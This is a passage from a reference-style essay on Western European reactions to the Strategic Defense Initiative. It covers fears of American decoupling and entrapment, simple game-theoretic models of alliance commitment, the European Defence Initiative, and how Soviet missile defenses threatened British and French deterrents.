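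A shield over America would have moved the allies from the fear of being abandoned toward the fear of being dragged into a war, without any choice of their own. In a Persian Gulf crisis, for example, a shielded president might push harder than an exposed one would have dared. Soviet commanders who expected war might then attack American airfields in West Germany, although West Germans had no part in the quarrel.

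Snyder notes that a state can restrain a reckless ally by threatening not to support it. West Europeans could hardly make that threat, because they depended directly on the United States for their defense, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. Levine adds that many Couplers already considered recent American presidents erratic, partly because of Reagan's raid on Libya. These Couplers therefore had little reason to want the United States to have more freedom of action.

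West Germans also had to ask what an American readiness "to use nuclear weapons to defend us" would mean in practice, since some of those weapons would probably explode in Germany. The Heritage paper tries to reassure them by arguing that defenses would help NATO's conventional forces hold out, so that NATO would need nuclear weapons later or not at all. A president could be readier to use nuclear weapons and also need them less, but a shield over American cities would only make the president readier. Reducing the need would take separate defenses for NATO's bases in Europe. Levine found American supporters of the alliance divided over whether SDI would delay nuclear use, and most Couplers thought it would not.

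Betts (2025) sees both fears as part of a constant dilemma that is usually dormant but that Donald Trump has brought back into view. He writes that distrust of the American promise pushes allies toward nuclear forces of their own, while fear of an unnecessary nuclear war gives them reason to limit Washington's ability to drag them into one. Rubin (2026) uses Snyder's dilemma to argue that an ally may be justified in breaking its duty to defend a partner when it reasonably believes that the partner is very likely about to entrap it. If allies reason like this, a patron that grows bolder may have fewer allies beside it when a war comes.

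How safe a shield would make America also depended on the Soviet response. The Soviet Union could add warheads, decoys or low-flying missiles until American cities were as exposed as before. Broad quotes France's representative at the Geneva disarmament conference, who said that the announcement of SDI was itself a spur to redouble work on offensive weapons. Caldwell's survey of the debate adds that a shield could provoke a Soviet first strike, presumably before the shield was finished.

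Soviet countermeasures are a good argument against the claim that SDI would make America bolder, and an equally good one against the fear of decoupling, because an America still exposed to attack would still share Europe's danger. A critic of SDI could not easily maintain both that Moscow would soon defeat the shield and that Washington would withdraw behind it, unless he expected American leaders to believe in a shield that Soviet leaders knew to be useless. An ally would have good reason to dread that combination, since the United States would then act boldly while the danger was as great as ever.

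### A model of the patron's decision

In a 1984 interview Claude Cheysson, the French foreign minister, imagined an America that thought itself safe behind "a Maginot Line in space" while shorter-range missiles threatened its allies. (The Maginot Line was the French border fortification that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940.) He asked whether those allies could still believe in American protection. Perle's anonymous minister had pictured the same situation, with America covered and Europe not, and he liked it. Both men reasoned logically, but they had different ideas of what would move a president to fight.

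A simple model shows what each of them had to assume. It is an illustration devised for this reference, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the participants in the debate. It has five quantities:

- *a* is the value of the ally to the patron in itself, including trade, friendship and the wish to keep a rival from taking the ally over.
- *b* is the extra stake from shared danger, that is, the nuclear damage the patron would expect at home if it stayed out and could avoid by fighting.
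- *c* is the nuclear damage the patron expects at home if it fights.
- *K* stands for all the other costs of the war, such as dead soldiers.
- *e* is the share of the nuclear danger that the shield removes, from 0 for no shield to 1 for a perfect one.

The patron fights if *a* + *b*(1 − *e*) is greater than *c*(1 − *e*) + *K*. The shield affects both sides of the inequality because it reduces both the damage the patron would suffer by fighting, as Frost said, and the damage it would suffer by staying out, as Cheysson feared.

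| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *K* | No shield | Shield with *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheysson's America | 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 70 against 60: fights | 22 against 28: stays out |
| Frost's America | 30 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 against 70: stays out | 32 against 30: fights |

The same shield has opposite effects on these two patrons. To see why, move everything to one side. The patron fights if

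(*a* − *K*) + (*b* − *c*)(1 − *e*) > 0.

A perfect shield removes the second term and leaves *a* − *K*. A shield therefore decouples only if the sum is positive without it and becomes negative as *e* rises toward 1. This requires *a* to be less than *K*, and *b* to exceed *c* by more than the shortfall, *K* − *a*. For Cheysson's America, the shortfall is 10 and *b* exceeds *c* by 20, so the patron drops its guarantee only once the shield removes half the danger.

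The strengthening argument needs the opposite conditions. The ally must be worth more than the ordinary costs of war, and *c* must exceed *b* by more than the surplus, *a* − *K*. Frost's America has a surplus of 10 and a *c* that exceeds *b* by 40, so it begins to fight only when the shield removes more than three quarters of the danger. The shield must be very good to do this, because *e* measures danger rather than the number of warheads. If 200 out of 2,000 warheads get through, they do far more than a tenth of the damage that all 2,000 would do, since the attacker can aim several at each of the largest cities and be fairly sure that one will arrive.

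The shield does not change any other patron's decision. A patron that values its ally highly and has little to fear from the war will fight with or without a shield. It will stay out either way if it cares little for the ally and the ally's fall would not endanger it much.

### Which America did the allies have?

The requirement that *a* be less than *K* is demanding, because a patron that met it would refuse to fight for its ally even if the war carried no nuclear risk. A European who feared decoupling was therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that Americans would not fight an ordinary war for Western Europe. Americans had already fought two such wars, and the lives of the American troops stationed there also count toward *a*. Snyder's account of American dependence on the allies also suggests a high *a*, since the Soviet Union would have been a much stronger rival if it controlled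 West Germany's industry.

That could have changed. Levine describes a small group of American "Withdrawers", most of them on the political right, who wanted the United States to leave NATO or sharply reduce its commitment. They thought the Europeans were soft on the Soviet Union, paid too little for their own defense, and tied down American power that Washington needed elsewhere. The Heritage paper names budget cuts, isolationism on the left and resentment of European allies as likelier causes of a "Fortress America" than SDI. All of these either lower *a* or raise *K*. If enough Americans had come to agree with the Withdrawers, a shield could have been decisive, because fear for their own cities would have been their main remaining reason to stay committed to Europe.

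The requirement that *b* exceed *c* is harder to judge, because whether it is met depends on when the patron decides. In peacetime, when the aim is to prevent a war, *b* may be large and *c* small, as Europeans tended to see it. After a Soviet invasion, *c* would almost certainly exceed *b*, and supporters of a shield usually had this later moment in mind. The fear of decoupling is therefore more persuasive as an account of why the United States would go on making its promise, while the strengthening argument is more persuasive on whether a president would keep it.

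The model leaves out a good deal. It treats war as a single yes-or-no decision, although flexible response was a series of steps. It doesn't include Soviet decisions about whether to attack, build countermeasures or add a shield. It holds the patron's values fixed, but a country that felt safe might gradually lose interest in its allies, which would lower *a*. It also leaves out whether the ally wants the patron to fight in the way the patron would choose.

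It also assumes that the shield reduces *b* and *c* by the same proportion, and the condition on *a* and *K* depends on this assumption. A light shield might stop the few warheads that would reach a neutral America by accident or as a warning, but fail against the massive attack that an America at war could expect. Suppose a patron has *a* = 30, *b* = 40, *c* = 40 and *K* = 20. Without a shield it fights, because *a* + *b* is 70 and *K* + *c* is only 60. If a light shield removes 80 percent of *b* but only 10 percent of *c*, the sums become 38 and 56, and the patron stays out even though it values the ally more than it fears the ordinary losses of war. On these numbers a small shield is more dangerous to an ally than a large one, so Europeans who distrusted Sentinel because it might grow were perhaps worrying about the wrong thing.

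### Powell's model of nuclear bargaining

The argument that missile defenses strengthen American commitments continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official under President Clinton, warned in 2000 that without defenses an aggressor might think it could keep the United States from meeting its commitments by threatening American cities. The strategist Keith Payne had made a similar case in 1995, and in 2022 he was a contributing editor of the National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence, Extended Deterrence, Assurance and Missile Defense in the Emerging Threat Environment*. The institute's *Re-examining National Missile Defense* (2025) cites Russia's war on Ukraine, where Moscow has used such threats "to apparent effect" to ward off interference. But Ukraine is not an American ally, and Western leaders who feared escalation had to consider European cities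 as well as American ones.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, tested this reasoning with a formal model after President George W. Bush had ordered a defense against small missile forces. Powell starts from the old problem that if each side can destroy the other, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in the 1960s that a state can still put pressure on its opponent by taking steps, such as entering a limited war, that raise the risk of events getting out of control. Both sides run this risk, and it rises until one of them finds it too high and gives in.

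In Powell's model a state's *resolve* is the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. Let *w* be its gain from prevailing, *s* its cost of giving in and *d* its cost if the crisis ends in a nuclear attack. Holding out at a risk *r* is worthwhile as long as *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* is at least −*s*. Resolve is the largest *r* for which this is true:

*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

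A shield with effectiveness *e* reduces the damage from an attack to (1 − *e*)*d* and changes nothing else, so resolve goes up. For example, if *w* is 10, *s* is zero and *d* is 90, resolve is 10 percent without a shield. It rises to about 18 percent when *e* is 0.5, 36 percent when *e* is 0.8, and 69 percent when *e* is 0.95. More than half of the total increase comes from raising *e* from 0.8 to 0.95.

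Powell then models a crisis in which the United States decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear power, which decides whether to resist. If it resists, the two bid against each other in the risk they will run, as in an auction where everybody pays, and both run the risk reached when the first one quits. Neither knows the other's exact resolve. In the simplest version, where each side sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer would add little to its chance of winning.

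A shield does make the United States more likely to intervene and its opponent more likely to back down, as supporters of missile defense say, but Powell finds that these effects are very small unless the shield is very good. He also finds that the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States at first rises as the shield improves, and falls below its original level only when the shield is almost flawless. The chance that a warhead reaches an American target follows the same pattern, even though the shield stops some warheads. Charles Glaser and Fetter (2001) had earlier warned that overconfidence in a defense could lead the United States into danger. In Powell's model the risk rises even though nobody overestimates the shield, because American leaders accept more risk when a nuclear attack would hurt them less.

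His model therefore supports the strengthening argument, but it also implies a drawback. It could not have supported the fear of decoupling, because *w* and *s* stay the same when the shield goes up. In the model, the United States has no stake that depends on its own exposure, which means that *b* in the earlier illustration is zero.

One can add such a stake to Powell's formula, which he does not do. Let the cost of giving in be *s* + *b*(1 − *e*), so that a state which gives in remains in some danger and a shield reduces that danger too. Resolve becomes

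*R* = (*w* + *s* + *b*(1 − *e*))/(*w* + *d*(1 − *e*)).

With shared danger in the formula, a better shield lowers resolve only if *bw* is greater than *d*(*w* + *s*), which requires *b* to be greater than *d*. Powell rules this out by assuming that giving in is never worse than a nuclear attack, so the shield still makes the United States more resolute. This is because the formula omits *K*, the ordinary cost of war, and without it the ally is always worth fighting for once the nuclear danger is gone. Powell's full game includes the cost of conventional fighting but not *b*, and decoupling needs both. In both models, therefore, a patron that would fight for its ally in a world without nuclear weapons does not become less willing to do so when a shield reduces all of its nuclear dangers equally.

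Powell's findings about risk carry over to Europe less easily. The curves in which risk rises assume a very determined opponent, one that the United States is 90 percent sure has a resolve of at least 10 percent, and he calls his numbers merely suggestive. In his model, the danger is greatest when neither side can tell which is more resolute. If the opponent starts with a clear advantage, a moderately good shield makes the contest more even and so more dangerous. That fits a regional dispute far from home, where American interests, in Glaser and Fetter's words, "are not truly vital". In Western Europe, NATO was defending its own territory and had probably always been the more resolute side. If so, a shield would have made its advantage clearer and a crisis less likely. But if Moscow had begun to think that the Americans were wavering, the same shield could have turned a clear Soviet advantage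 into a more even and more dangerous contest.

Powell later added the balance of military strength to the model. In this version, the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. That is encouraging for anyone who hoped that a bolder America would keep the Soviet Union cautious. The model also formalizes the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that states which feel safe from all-out nuclear war may be readier to fight smaller wars. Europeans had feared something similar if both superpowers had shields.

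Experiments with human players are a looser test than equations. Spring's *Nuclear Games* (2008) describes exercises that the Heritage Foundation ran between November 2004 and January 2005 to see how missile defenses affect stability. Policy experts played seven nuclear-armed countries in a setting modeled on Asia. West Germany in 1983 had no nuclear weapons of its own and relied on one protector, so its problem was rather different from that of any player in the game.

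Powell's game has no ally in it either. The United States does better on average with its shield because it gets its way more often, and an ally would share in that benefit. But the crisis becomes dangerous through conventional fighting, and Powell sets the American loss from that fighting at one percent of the loss from a nuclear attack. The loss would have been much greater for West Germans, because the fighting would have taken place in their country.

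## Whether Europe could be protected too

Cheysson and Perle's anonymous minister both imagined a shield that covered the United States and left Europe open. If it also covered Europe, Europeans could no longer complain that America had escaped a danger they still faced. Reagan had raised that hope when he spoke of allied soil, but the original plan for SDI contained nothing specific for the allies, as Reiss notes in *Europe* (2009). According to Hughes, American officials who explained the program seemed to be thinking mainly of intercontinental missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. At first Europeans heard little about the SS-20s aimed at them.

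### Short flights and slow warheads

A Soviet missile fired at the United States would have taken nearly half an hour to arrive. Caldwell (1985), in *Star Wars*, a review of the debate for a State Department seminar, gives three to five minutes for the powered ascent, about 20 for the coast through space and two or three for the final descent. Yost reports a French general's estimate that a missile from the Soviet Union would reach France in 10 to 12 minutes, of which the defender could use at most four. Targets closer to the border had even less time. *Defending America's Allies from Short-Range Soviet Missiles* (1987), a Heritage Foundation paper in favor of such defenses, puts some flights at three to four minutes. France had ruled out a missile defense of its own in 1972 because it would cost too much and probably fail.

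Short range also helps the defender, because a missile that does not have far to go does not need to fly fast. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the lowest launch speed that will carry a missile a distance *R* is

*v* = √(*gR*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and the flight then lasts

*t* = √(2*R*/*g*).

A warhead comes down about as fast as its missile went up, and both its speed and its flight time grow with the square root of the range. A missile with a quarter of the range therefore gives the defender half as much time but arrives at half the speed. The Soviet SS-21, with a range of 75 miles, would fly for about two and a half minutes and arrive at 0.7 miles a second. The SS-22, with a range of 650 miles, would fly for nearly eight minutes and arrive at two miles a second. An intercontinental warhead arrives at more than four miles a second. These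 are rough figures, and an attacker could shorten the flight by choosing a flatter path. But the air slows warheads further and helps the defender tell them from decoys. Sensors in the region could also follow a short-range missile for most of its flight, whereas the curve of the Earth hides much of an intercontinental missile's path.

Weapons in orbit were much less useful for Europe than for the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans Seeking a ‘Mini-Star Wars’ System*, space-based weapons could probably neither detect nor intercept an SS-21, because it stayed inside the atmosphere for almost its whole flight. The SS-20 and SS-22 rose high enough for such weapons to have a chance, but cruise missiles and aircraft flew too low. In Caldwell's account, SDI's supporters replied that low-flying weapons were already a threat and required better air defenses in any case.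 That was true, but many more of these weapons could reach Europe than the United States.

The same supporters thought three or four layers of defense were achievable, each stopping 80 percent of what reached it. If the layers fail independently, three of them let through 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A missile that only the last layer can reach gets through one time in five. If 1,000 warheads were fired at each continent, and only the last layer could reach those aimed at Europe, 8 would land in America and 200 in Europe, even with equally good interceptors in both places. A president could therefore promise both continents the same protection in good faith and still leave Europe much less protected.

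### NATO's verdict of 1968 and what had changed

NATO had already considered and rejected a missile defense in Europe. In April 1968 the Nuclear Planning Group concluded that it would cost too much, would not be totally effective and might compromise arms talks between the superpowers. Healey reportedly stressed the cost and the poor prospects against a Soviet attack. The American Patriot missile, which began as a study in the mid-1960s, was originally supposed to shoot down missiles as well as aircraft, but the United States dropped that requirement, partly because of the allies' recommendation.

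Holst was more hopeful about the technology, since the slower warheads of medium-range missiles made a reasonably effective defense of Europe seem possible. But he thought the politics would be harder. Interceptors of the time were so inaccurate that they needed nuclear warheads, and he expected Europeans to worry about accidents and abuse. Yost adds that such a system would have to fire automatically. The allies would therefore have had to agree in advance to nuclear explosions overhead, knowing that a false alarm might trigger them.

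By the mid-1980s better sensors and computers had made it plausible to destroy a warhead by hitting it or by setting off an ordinary explosive nearby. This largely answered Holst's objection, although engineers still disagreed about how reliable such interceptors would be.

Soviet missiles had also become accurate enough to do serious damage without nuclear warheads. The Washington Institute's *nato israel and tactical missile challenge* cites a calculation that three SS-23s could temporarily knock out an American air base in Germany. "Not totally effective" is a much weaker objection to a defense against such an attack than it was in 1968, because a base may keep working after one hit, whereas one nuclear hit destroys a city. If a defense stops half the missiles, the attacker also needs about six for each base instead of three.

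The old conclusion still held for a nuclear attack. Yost quotes a 1979 estimate that NATO had at most about 300 military installations worth attacking with a nuclear weapon, and that the Soviet Union had ten delivery systems for each. If ten warheads come at one airfield and the defense has an 80 percent chance of stopping each, the airfield escapes only about one time in nine. Some Soviet intercontinental missiles probably also had European targets, so a complete defense would have had to stop the fastest warheads too. Even a successful interception of a chemical warhead over West Germany might spread the chemicals there.

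Arms control was a stronger objection than it had been in 1968, when the allies feared for talks that had not yet begun, because the ABM Treaty was now at risk. Advocates took the treaty to permit defenses against shorter-range missiles because it did not mention them. *Tactical defense initiative for Western Europe*, a critical article, counters that most of the SDI technologies suitable for Europe would violate the treaty if deployed. Yost had noticed that the better a tactical missile defense worked, the more it would resemble a forbidden strategic one, so a rather poor system would be the easiest to get the public to accept.

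### The European Defence Initiative

American strategists soon saw that tactical missile defense might calm the allies. Hoffman's panel recommended research on it in the months after Reagan's speech, and Stars and Stripes (1985) reports that the panel hoped this would reduce allied anxieties about a weakening American commitment. The idea became prominent in late 1985 as the European Defence Initiative, a proposal to give Western Europe its own defenses against the missiles that threatened it.

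Its best-known advocate was Wörner, the West German defense minister. He was at first skeptical of SDI, according to the Heritage Foundation, but came to want a non-nuclear European system whatever the Americans decided about theirs. He feared a surprise missile attack with conventional warheads on command centers, airfields and ammunition stores. The missiles would break up the runways to ground NATO's aircraft, then destroy the aircraft, while Soviet ground forces invaded. Washington would have to choose between starting a nuclear war and probably losing a conventional one. A defense that kept the airfields open would at least delay that choice. Wörner also pointed out that the same missiles threatened American soldiers in Europe.

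The project was therefore quite different from a shield over cities. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Eyes New Defense of Its Own*, an opinion article, describes a first step that would mainly improve defenses against aircraft and cruise missiles. West German planners wanted to follow this with a real missile defense, and in the article's view Wörner did too. But he played this down in public, because Europeans would have to pay for the missile defense and because Chancellor Helmut Kohl was nervous about seeming too close to SDI.

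Defending Europe against missiles would have been expensive. Patriot was going to cost $11 billion by about 1990 as a defense against aircraft alone, and the Los Angeles Times expected an upgrade against missiles to add billions more. The RAND Corporation estimated that an upgraded unit would cost about $100 million and a new asphalt runway $5 million, so NATO could have built about 20 spare runways for the price of one unit. A runway needs no interceptors, but it does not protect the aircraft parked beside it. These figures do not give the price of a complete European system, which would have depended on how many places it covered. Adding missiles and decoys might also have cost the Soviet Union less than stopping them would have cost NATO.

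The United States did not seem to treat missile defense for Europe as urgent. The Army's budget for tactical missile defense fell from almost $100 million to about $30 million in the two years after SDI began to absorb attention and money. In February 1986 the Christian Science Monitor's *Europe, too, tilts at windmills* dismissed the European Defence Initiative as mainly a sales pitch for SDI. That was unfair to Wörner, who was sincerely worried about Soviet conventional missiles, but it is consistent with the Pentagon's budget. General James Abrahamson, the head of the SDI office, openly disliked treating Europe as a separate problem. He thought American and allied security were tied together and that their defense should be too.

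Funding then began to return. The SDI office hired seven multinational groups of companies for initial studies of how a European defense might be structured. For fiscal year 1987, Congress set aside $50 million for joint work with allies, who had to match it. This was less than 2 percent of SDI's $3.2 billion budget, but Senator Dan Quayle, who sponsored the measure, expected a deployed system in the early 1990s.

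In Europe, the proposal became committee work on air defense. The British government told Parliament in June 1986 that studies should proceed under NATO, probably in its Air Defence Committee (Hansard 1986). NATO defense ministers approved the drafting of guidelines that summer, without committing any country to build a defense. The INF Treaty of December 1987 covered the SS-20, SS-22 and SS-23, and much of the threat that Wörner had described disappeared with those missiles.

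*Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1993 review by the congressional auditors at GAO, put American spending on missile defense since 1985 at $30.4 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Future of Theater Missile Defense* (1994) found that the United States still had "very limited means" to protect its allies' populations from ballistic missiles. NATO got its own ballistic missile defense much later, to counter a different enemy from the Soviet Union.

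### What the allies would still have had to fear

The Heritage Foundation argued in 1985 that the case for defenses depends on who has them and how well they work. The fear of decoupling depends on the same two things, but people usually discussed it as if Europe would have no protection.

In that case every version of the fear still applies, from American withdrawal to a war confined to Europe. Supporters of a bolder America also tended to overlook that if Moscow could no longer hurt American cities, it could still threaten European ones to hold Washington back. A president who did not fear for Chicago might be ready to escalate, but the West German government might beg him not to because the Soviets could still strike Hamburg.

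Wörner and the Americans were really discussing partial coverage, meaning a defense of airfields, missile sites and command posts. Its most obvious weakness is that it leaves cities exposed. Hughes warns that an enemy who can no longer be sure of destroying military targets might aim at unprotected cities instead. This objection is good if the enemy wants to coerce a government but weaker if he wants to win a war quickly, because destroying Hamburg does not close an airfield in the Rhineland. West Germans had a more immediate reason to worry, because the Soviet Union might fire more nuclear warheads at each defended base, and many of those bases had towns nearby.

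A larger attack would also be harder for Washington to treat as limited. Yost therefore thought that forcing the Soviet Union to attack on a larger scale would strengthen coupling by making American retaliation more likely. This would help deterrence, but it would not protect the people near the base if deterrence failed.

Partial coverage could also have revived the quarrel over decoupling within Europe. Holst had expected that disputes over which places to defend would divide the alliance. Belgians in a town without interceptors could have asked whether a protected West Germany would still risk war for them, as Bonn was asking about the United States.

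But a partial European defense might have arrived first. Hoffman told the Los Angeles Times that one could be working by 1995, while a full SDI system would not be ready until early in the next century. On that schedule, NATO's bases in Europe would have had some protection for some years while American cities had none. The fear of decoupling does not apply to those years, because the United States would have been as exposed as before and so would have had the same stake in Europe.

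Protecting Europe as fully as America would have removed the complaint that America was making itself safer at Europe's expense, and made a nuclear war confined to Europe much less likely to destroy the continent. But it would not have restored the stake in Europe's defense that America had when it shared the danger. In the model of the patron's decision, that stake depends only on the shield over the patron, so a president whose own cities were safe would have had the same selfish reason to stay out of a European war whether or not West Germany had a shield too.

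Yost argues that a very thick missile defense of Europe could weaken Soviet nuclear blackmail so much that doubts about the American guarantee would become almost secondary. This is the best answer to the fear of decoupling, but it works only for nuclear threats. A missile shield does nothing to stop tanks, which were much of the reason NATO relied on nuclear weapons. Hughes reports that some allies suspected the Americans of offering defense as a substitute for extended deterrence, and that European leaders did not want missile defense if it made conventional war more likely.

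## What Soviet defenses would do to NATO's threats

The Soviet Union could also have built missile defenses. American missiles would then have done less harm, so a president who was willing to fight for Europe might still have failed to deter an attack. Johan Holst had raised this possibility during the Sentinel dispute, and the model of the patron's decision does not include it.

In the calculation behind Healey's figure, a 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter Moscow because the Soviet Union would lose twenty times as much from retaliation as it would gain by attacking. If a Soviet shield cut the loss to twice the gain, deterrence would require a chance of retaliation greater than one in three.

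In the earlier example, an American shield lowered the expected chance of retaliation from 60 percent to 30, which was still enough to deter Moscow. A Soviet shield alone would not make an attack worthwhile either, since 60 percent is well above the one-third chance then needed to deter it. With both shields, the chance of retaliation is 30 percent, just below a third, and the attack looks worthwhile. An ally could therefore consider either shield tolerable alone but the two together dangerous. This result assumes that an American shield makes retaliation less likely. If Frost was right that it makes retaliation more likely, Moscow would hold back even with both shields. The Soviet shield would also have to be very good, because cutting the loss by nine tenths requires stopping far more than nine tenths of the warheads.

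### Small strikes and large armies

Soviet missile defenses would have weakened the lower steps of flexible response first. If NATO was losing in Germany, it might fire a few nuclear weapons at or near Soviet territory. Hughes, who worked on SDI at the American mission to NATO from 1984 to 1987, explains that the alliance wanted such strikes to make Soviet leaders reconsider their aims. The option of limited strikes also gave a president an alternative to an all-out attack.

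Small strikes are the easiest to shoot down. If the Soviet Union had 100 interceptors that never missed, an American president who wanted ten warheads to reach their targets would have to launch 110. Yost points out that the larger such a strike is, the harder it is to tell from a general nuclear attack. Hughes adds that the Soviet reply might also be larger if it had to get past Western defenses. Lodal had recommended a light American shield because it would deprive Moscow of the option of small strikes, and a light Soviet shield would likewise deprive NATO of that option.

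Hughes doubts that NATO had much to lose here. General William Odom, then director of the National Security Agency, told the BBC in 1985 that Soviet military writing had no counterpart to the Western idea of deterrence. Soviet commanders who took any nuclear explosion for the start of a general war might not have noticed NATO's restraint. But limited strikes also mattered because they were perhaps the only nuclear order the president could bring himself to give. A Soviet shield would have made such strikes either pointless or much deadlier.

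Soviet superiority in tanks and artillery would then have counted for more. Yost expected extensive Soviet defenses to make the need for better conventional and battlefield nuclear forces in Europe more obvious, but he did not expect Europeans to welcome the cost. Their governments were already struggling to raise defense spending by about 3 percent a year. According to Hughes, since a ministerial meeting in Lisbon in 1952 the alliance had never come near the conventional strength its commanders thought necessary. Recent NATO commanders had expected to ask for nuclear weapons about a week into a war that was going badly.

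A shield over Soviet territory would not have stopped nuclear shells and short-range rockets fired at Soviet troops in Germany. NATO would therefore have depended more on these weapons, the ones West Germans least wanted used. Hughes calls it a "strange notion" that SDI would leave the allies to face the Red Army without nuclear weapons, because bombers and cruise missiles would also have remained. But the bombers and cruise missiles would have had to cross the most extensive air defenses in the world. Uchrinscko (1986), in *Threat and Opportunity*, a thesis on the Soviet view of SDI, counts thousands of surface-to-air missile systems and interceptor aircraft.

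### The British and French forces

Britain and France had few missiles, so even a modest Soviet missile defense could have stopped a large share of them. This mattered to Europeans who doubted the American guarantee. The Ministry of Defence's *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force* (1980), which explained why Britain was buying American Trident missiles, argued that a Soviet leader might believe he could impose his will on Europe without a nuclear war with the United States. It argued that he would be less likely to believe this if a second country, whose own survival was directly at stake, could also decide to retaliate. A Soviet defense that stopped British and French missiles would remove this second deterrent when Europeans had most reason to want it.

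This example compares the same interceptors against a small and a large arsenal. The small arsenal has 128 warheads, a full load for one Trident submarine carrying 16 missiles with eight warheads each. The large one has 2,100, roughly the number Uchrinscko gives for American land-based intercontinental missiles in 1985. Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying one warhead. The defenders spread their interceptors evenly over the incoming warheads and can protect every target.

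| Interceptors | Small arsenal: warheads that get through | Large arsenal: warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 48 (38%) | 2,020 (96%) |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 1,300 (62%) |

The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors. With 1,000, the defenders can aim seven or eight at every warhead in the small arsenal, but more than half of the warheads in the large arsenal face no interceptor. The table describes what the British and French feared. The actual Soviet defenses of the early 1980s covered only the region around Moscow.

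Decoys can help more of the small arsenal's warheads get through. If each of the 128 warheads travels with nine decoys that the defenders cannot tell apart from it, the defenders have to spread 1,000 interceptors over 1,280 objects. On average they shoot at 100 real warheads and destroy 80, so 48 get through, as many as got past 100 interceptors without decoys. Stocker's *Britain's Role in U.S. Missile Defense* (2004) quotes a 1961 British Ministry of Defence study, which judged that existing techniques could deal with a warhead on its own, but that nobody had an economic defense against warheads accompanied by decoys.

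### Chevaline, Trident and M4

The interceptors around Moscow were a particular problem for Britain because its planners wanted to be able to destroy the city. In 1962 British intelligence officials set two standards for the damage that would deter the Soviet Union, the loss of five cities or of twenty, and both lists included Moscow. *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), an anti-nuclear campaign group's study of official papers, reports that the ministry started a new review in 1972 because it feared that more Soviet interceptors would make Britain's Polaris submarine missiles ineffective.

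Britain responded with Chevaline, a program meant mainly to get its existing Polaris missiles past the defenses of one city. Successive governments kept it secret until 1980. It gave Polaris hardened warheads that separated early and could maneuver, along with advanced decoys. Yost puts the cost at nearly £1 billion between 1973 and 1980. Hansard (1980) records Francis Pym, the defense secretary, telling Parliament that the total would be about £1 billion, roughly six times the £165 million it cost to run the whole Polaris force that year.

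Yost asks why the ministry bothered, since the government had acknowledged that it might aim at dams, refineries, shipyards and nuclear reactors outside Moscow, which had no missile defenses. He answers that the ministry expected Soviet defenses to improve. The old insistence on being able to hit Moscow was probably another reason. The ministry also worried that if Britain had only a modest chance of doing intolerable damage, Soviet leaders might conclude that there was only a modest chance it would dare to try. In the calculation behind Healey's 5 percent, a Soviet shield would then lower both the expected chance of retaliation and the loss from it.

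A newspaper headline of September 1980 read *Britain develops unstoppable Polaris nuclear missile*. Less than five years later, according to Hansard, Defense Secretary Michael Heseltine told Parliament that the Soviet Union was substantially improving the Moscow defenses within the limits of the ABM Treaty. Unless the improvements fell well short of British expectations, he said, Chevaline, the £1 billion upgrade to Polaris, would be unable to overcome the defenses of the mid-1990s. Heseltine was justifying the purchase of Trident, so it suited him to predict a short life for Chevaline. But if he was even roughly right, Chevaline had given Britain little more than a decade's lead over a defense that the treaty kept small, and a defense of the whole Soviet Union would have been far harder to overcome.

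Trident had a longer range than Polaris and could send each of its warheads to a separate target. Pym expected it to cost between £4.5 billion and £5 billion over 15 years. The ministry had also considered cruise missiles, which a shield against ballistic missiles would not stop. It judged that eleven submarines with 80 cruise missiles each would be a less certain deterrent than five submarines with 16 Tridents each. The cruise missile force would also cost at least a third more to buy and about twice as much to run. The United States could plan to overwhelm Soviet air defenses with cruise missiles, but Britain could not do so on the same scale. Relying on the other weapons that some Americans said SDI left unaffected was therefore much harder for Britain than for the United States.

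France had the same difficulty. In the late 1960s analysts predicted that Soviet defenses would deprive the new French force of all credibility, but the ABM Treaty removed this threat. In 1978 a senior French defense planner, writing under a pseudonym, was confident that the M4, a submarine missile with several warheads, could exhaust the Soviet defenses as long as they stayed at their current level. According to Yost, French engineers planned to harden the warheads and space them so widely that one interceptor could not destroy two. But the chief of staff of the armed forces did not think it reasonable for France to have more than seven missile submarines by the end of the century, so it could not have matched a large Soviet shield by adding submarines.

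Yost also quotes the French foreign ministry's planning director as saying that revising the ABM Treaty would make the French force technically less credible against the Soviet Union. But when the foreign minister cautioned the Reagan administration against large missile defenses in February 1981, it was reportedly because they would create instability in Europe. Hughes found that once SDI began, French officials rarely objected that Soviet defenses would undercut their own force. Perhaps they did not want to draw attention to this weakness, since France's official position was that it was ready for better Soviet defenses.

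### What the Soviet Union was building

American officials replied that the Soviet Union had been working on strategic defenses before SDI began. They pointed to the modernization of Moscow's missile defense system, an anti-satellite weapon, extensive civil defense, air defenses that could stop some shorter-range missiles, and research into the same technologies that SDI was exploring. A large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia clearly violated the ABM Treaty. The officials presented SDI as a hedge, so that the United States would not have to start from nothing if the Soviet Union suddenly broke out of the treaty with a nationwide missile defense.

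Uchrinscko describes how the Americans applied this argument to Europe. Soviet defenses could stop the missiles that NATO needed for selective strikes, and a Soviet monopoly of such defenses would let Moscow control escalation by "deterring the US deterrent". Europeans who opposed SDI were making much the same argument about flexible response, but they disagreed with Washington about whether the Soviets would build defenses anyway or only in response to American ones.

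Uchrinscko thinks the need to hedge against Soviet defenses may have been the administration's best argument for SDI, because even governments that opposed the program, such as the French, recognized the threat. He also notes that Reagan's speech had not mentioned Soviet missile-defense research and that his officials gave it little emphasis until 1985. The argument was still an incomplete answer for Britain and France. An American shield would not have helped British warheads reach Moscow, but better decoys or a treaty limiting Soviet defenses would have.

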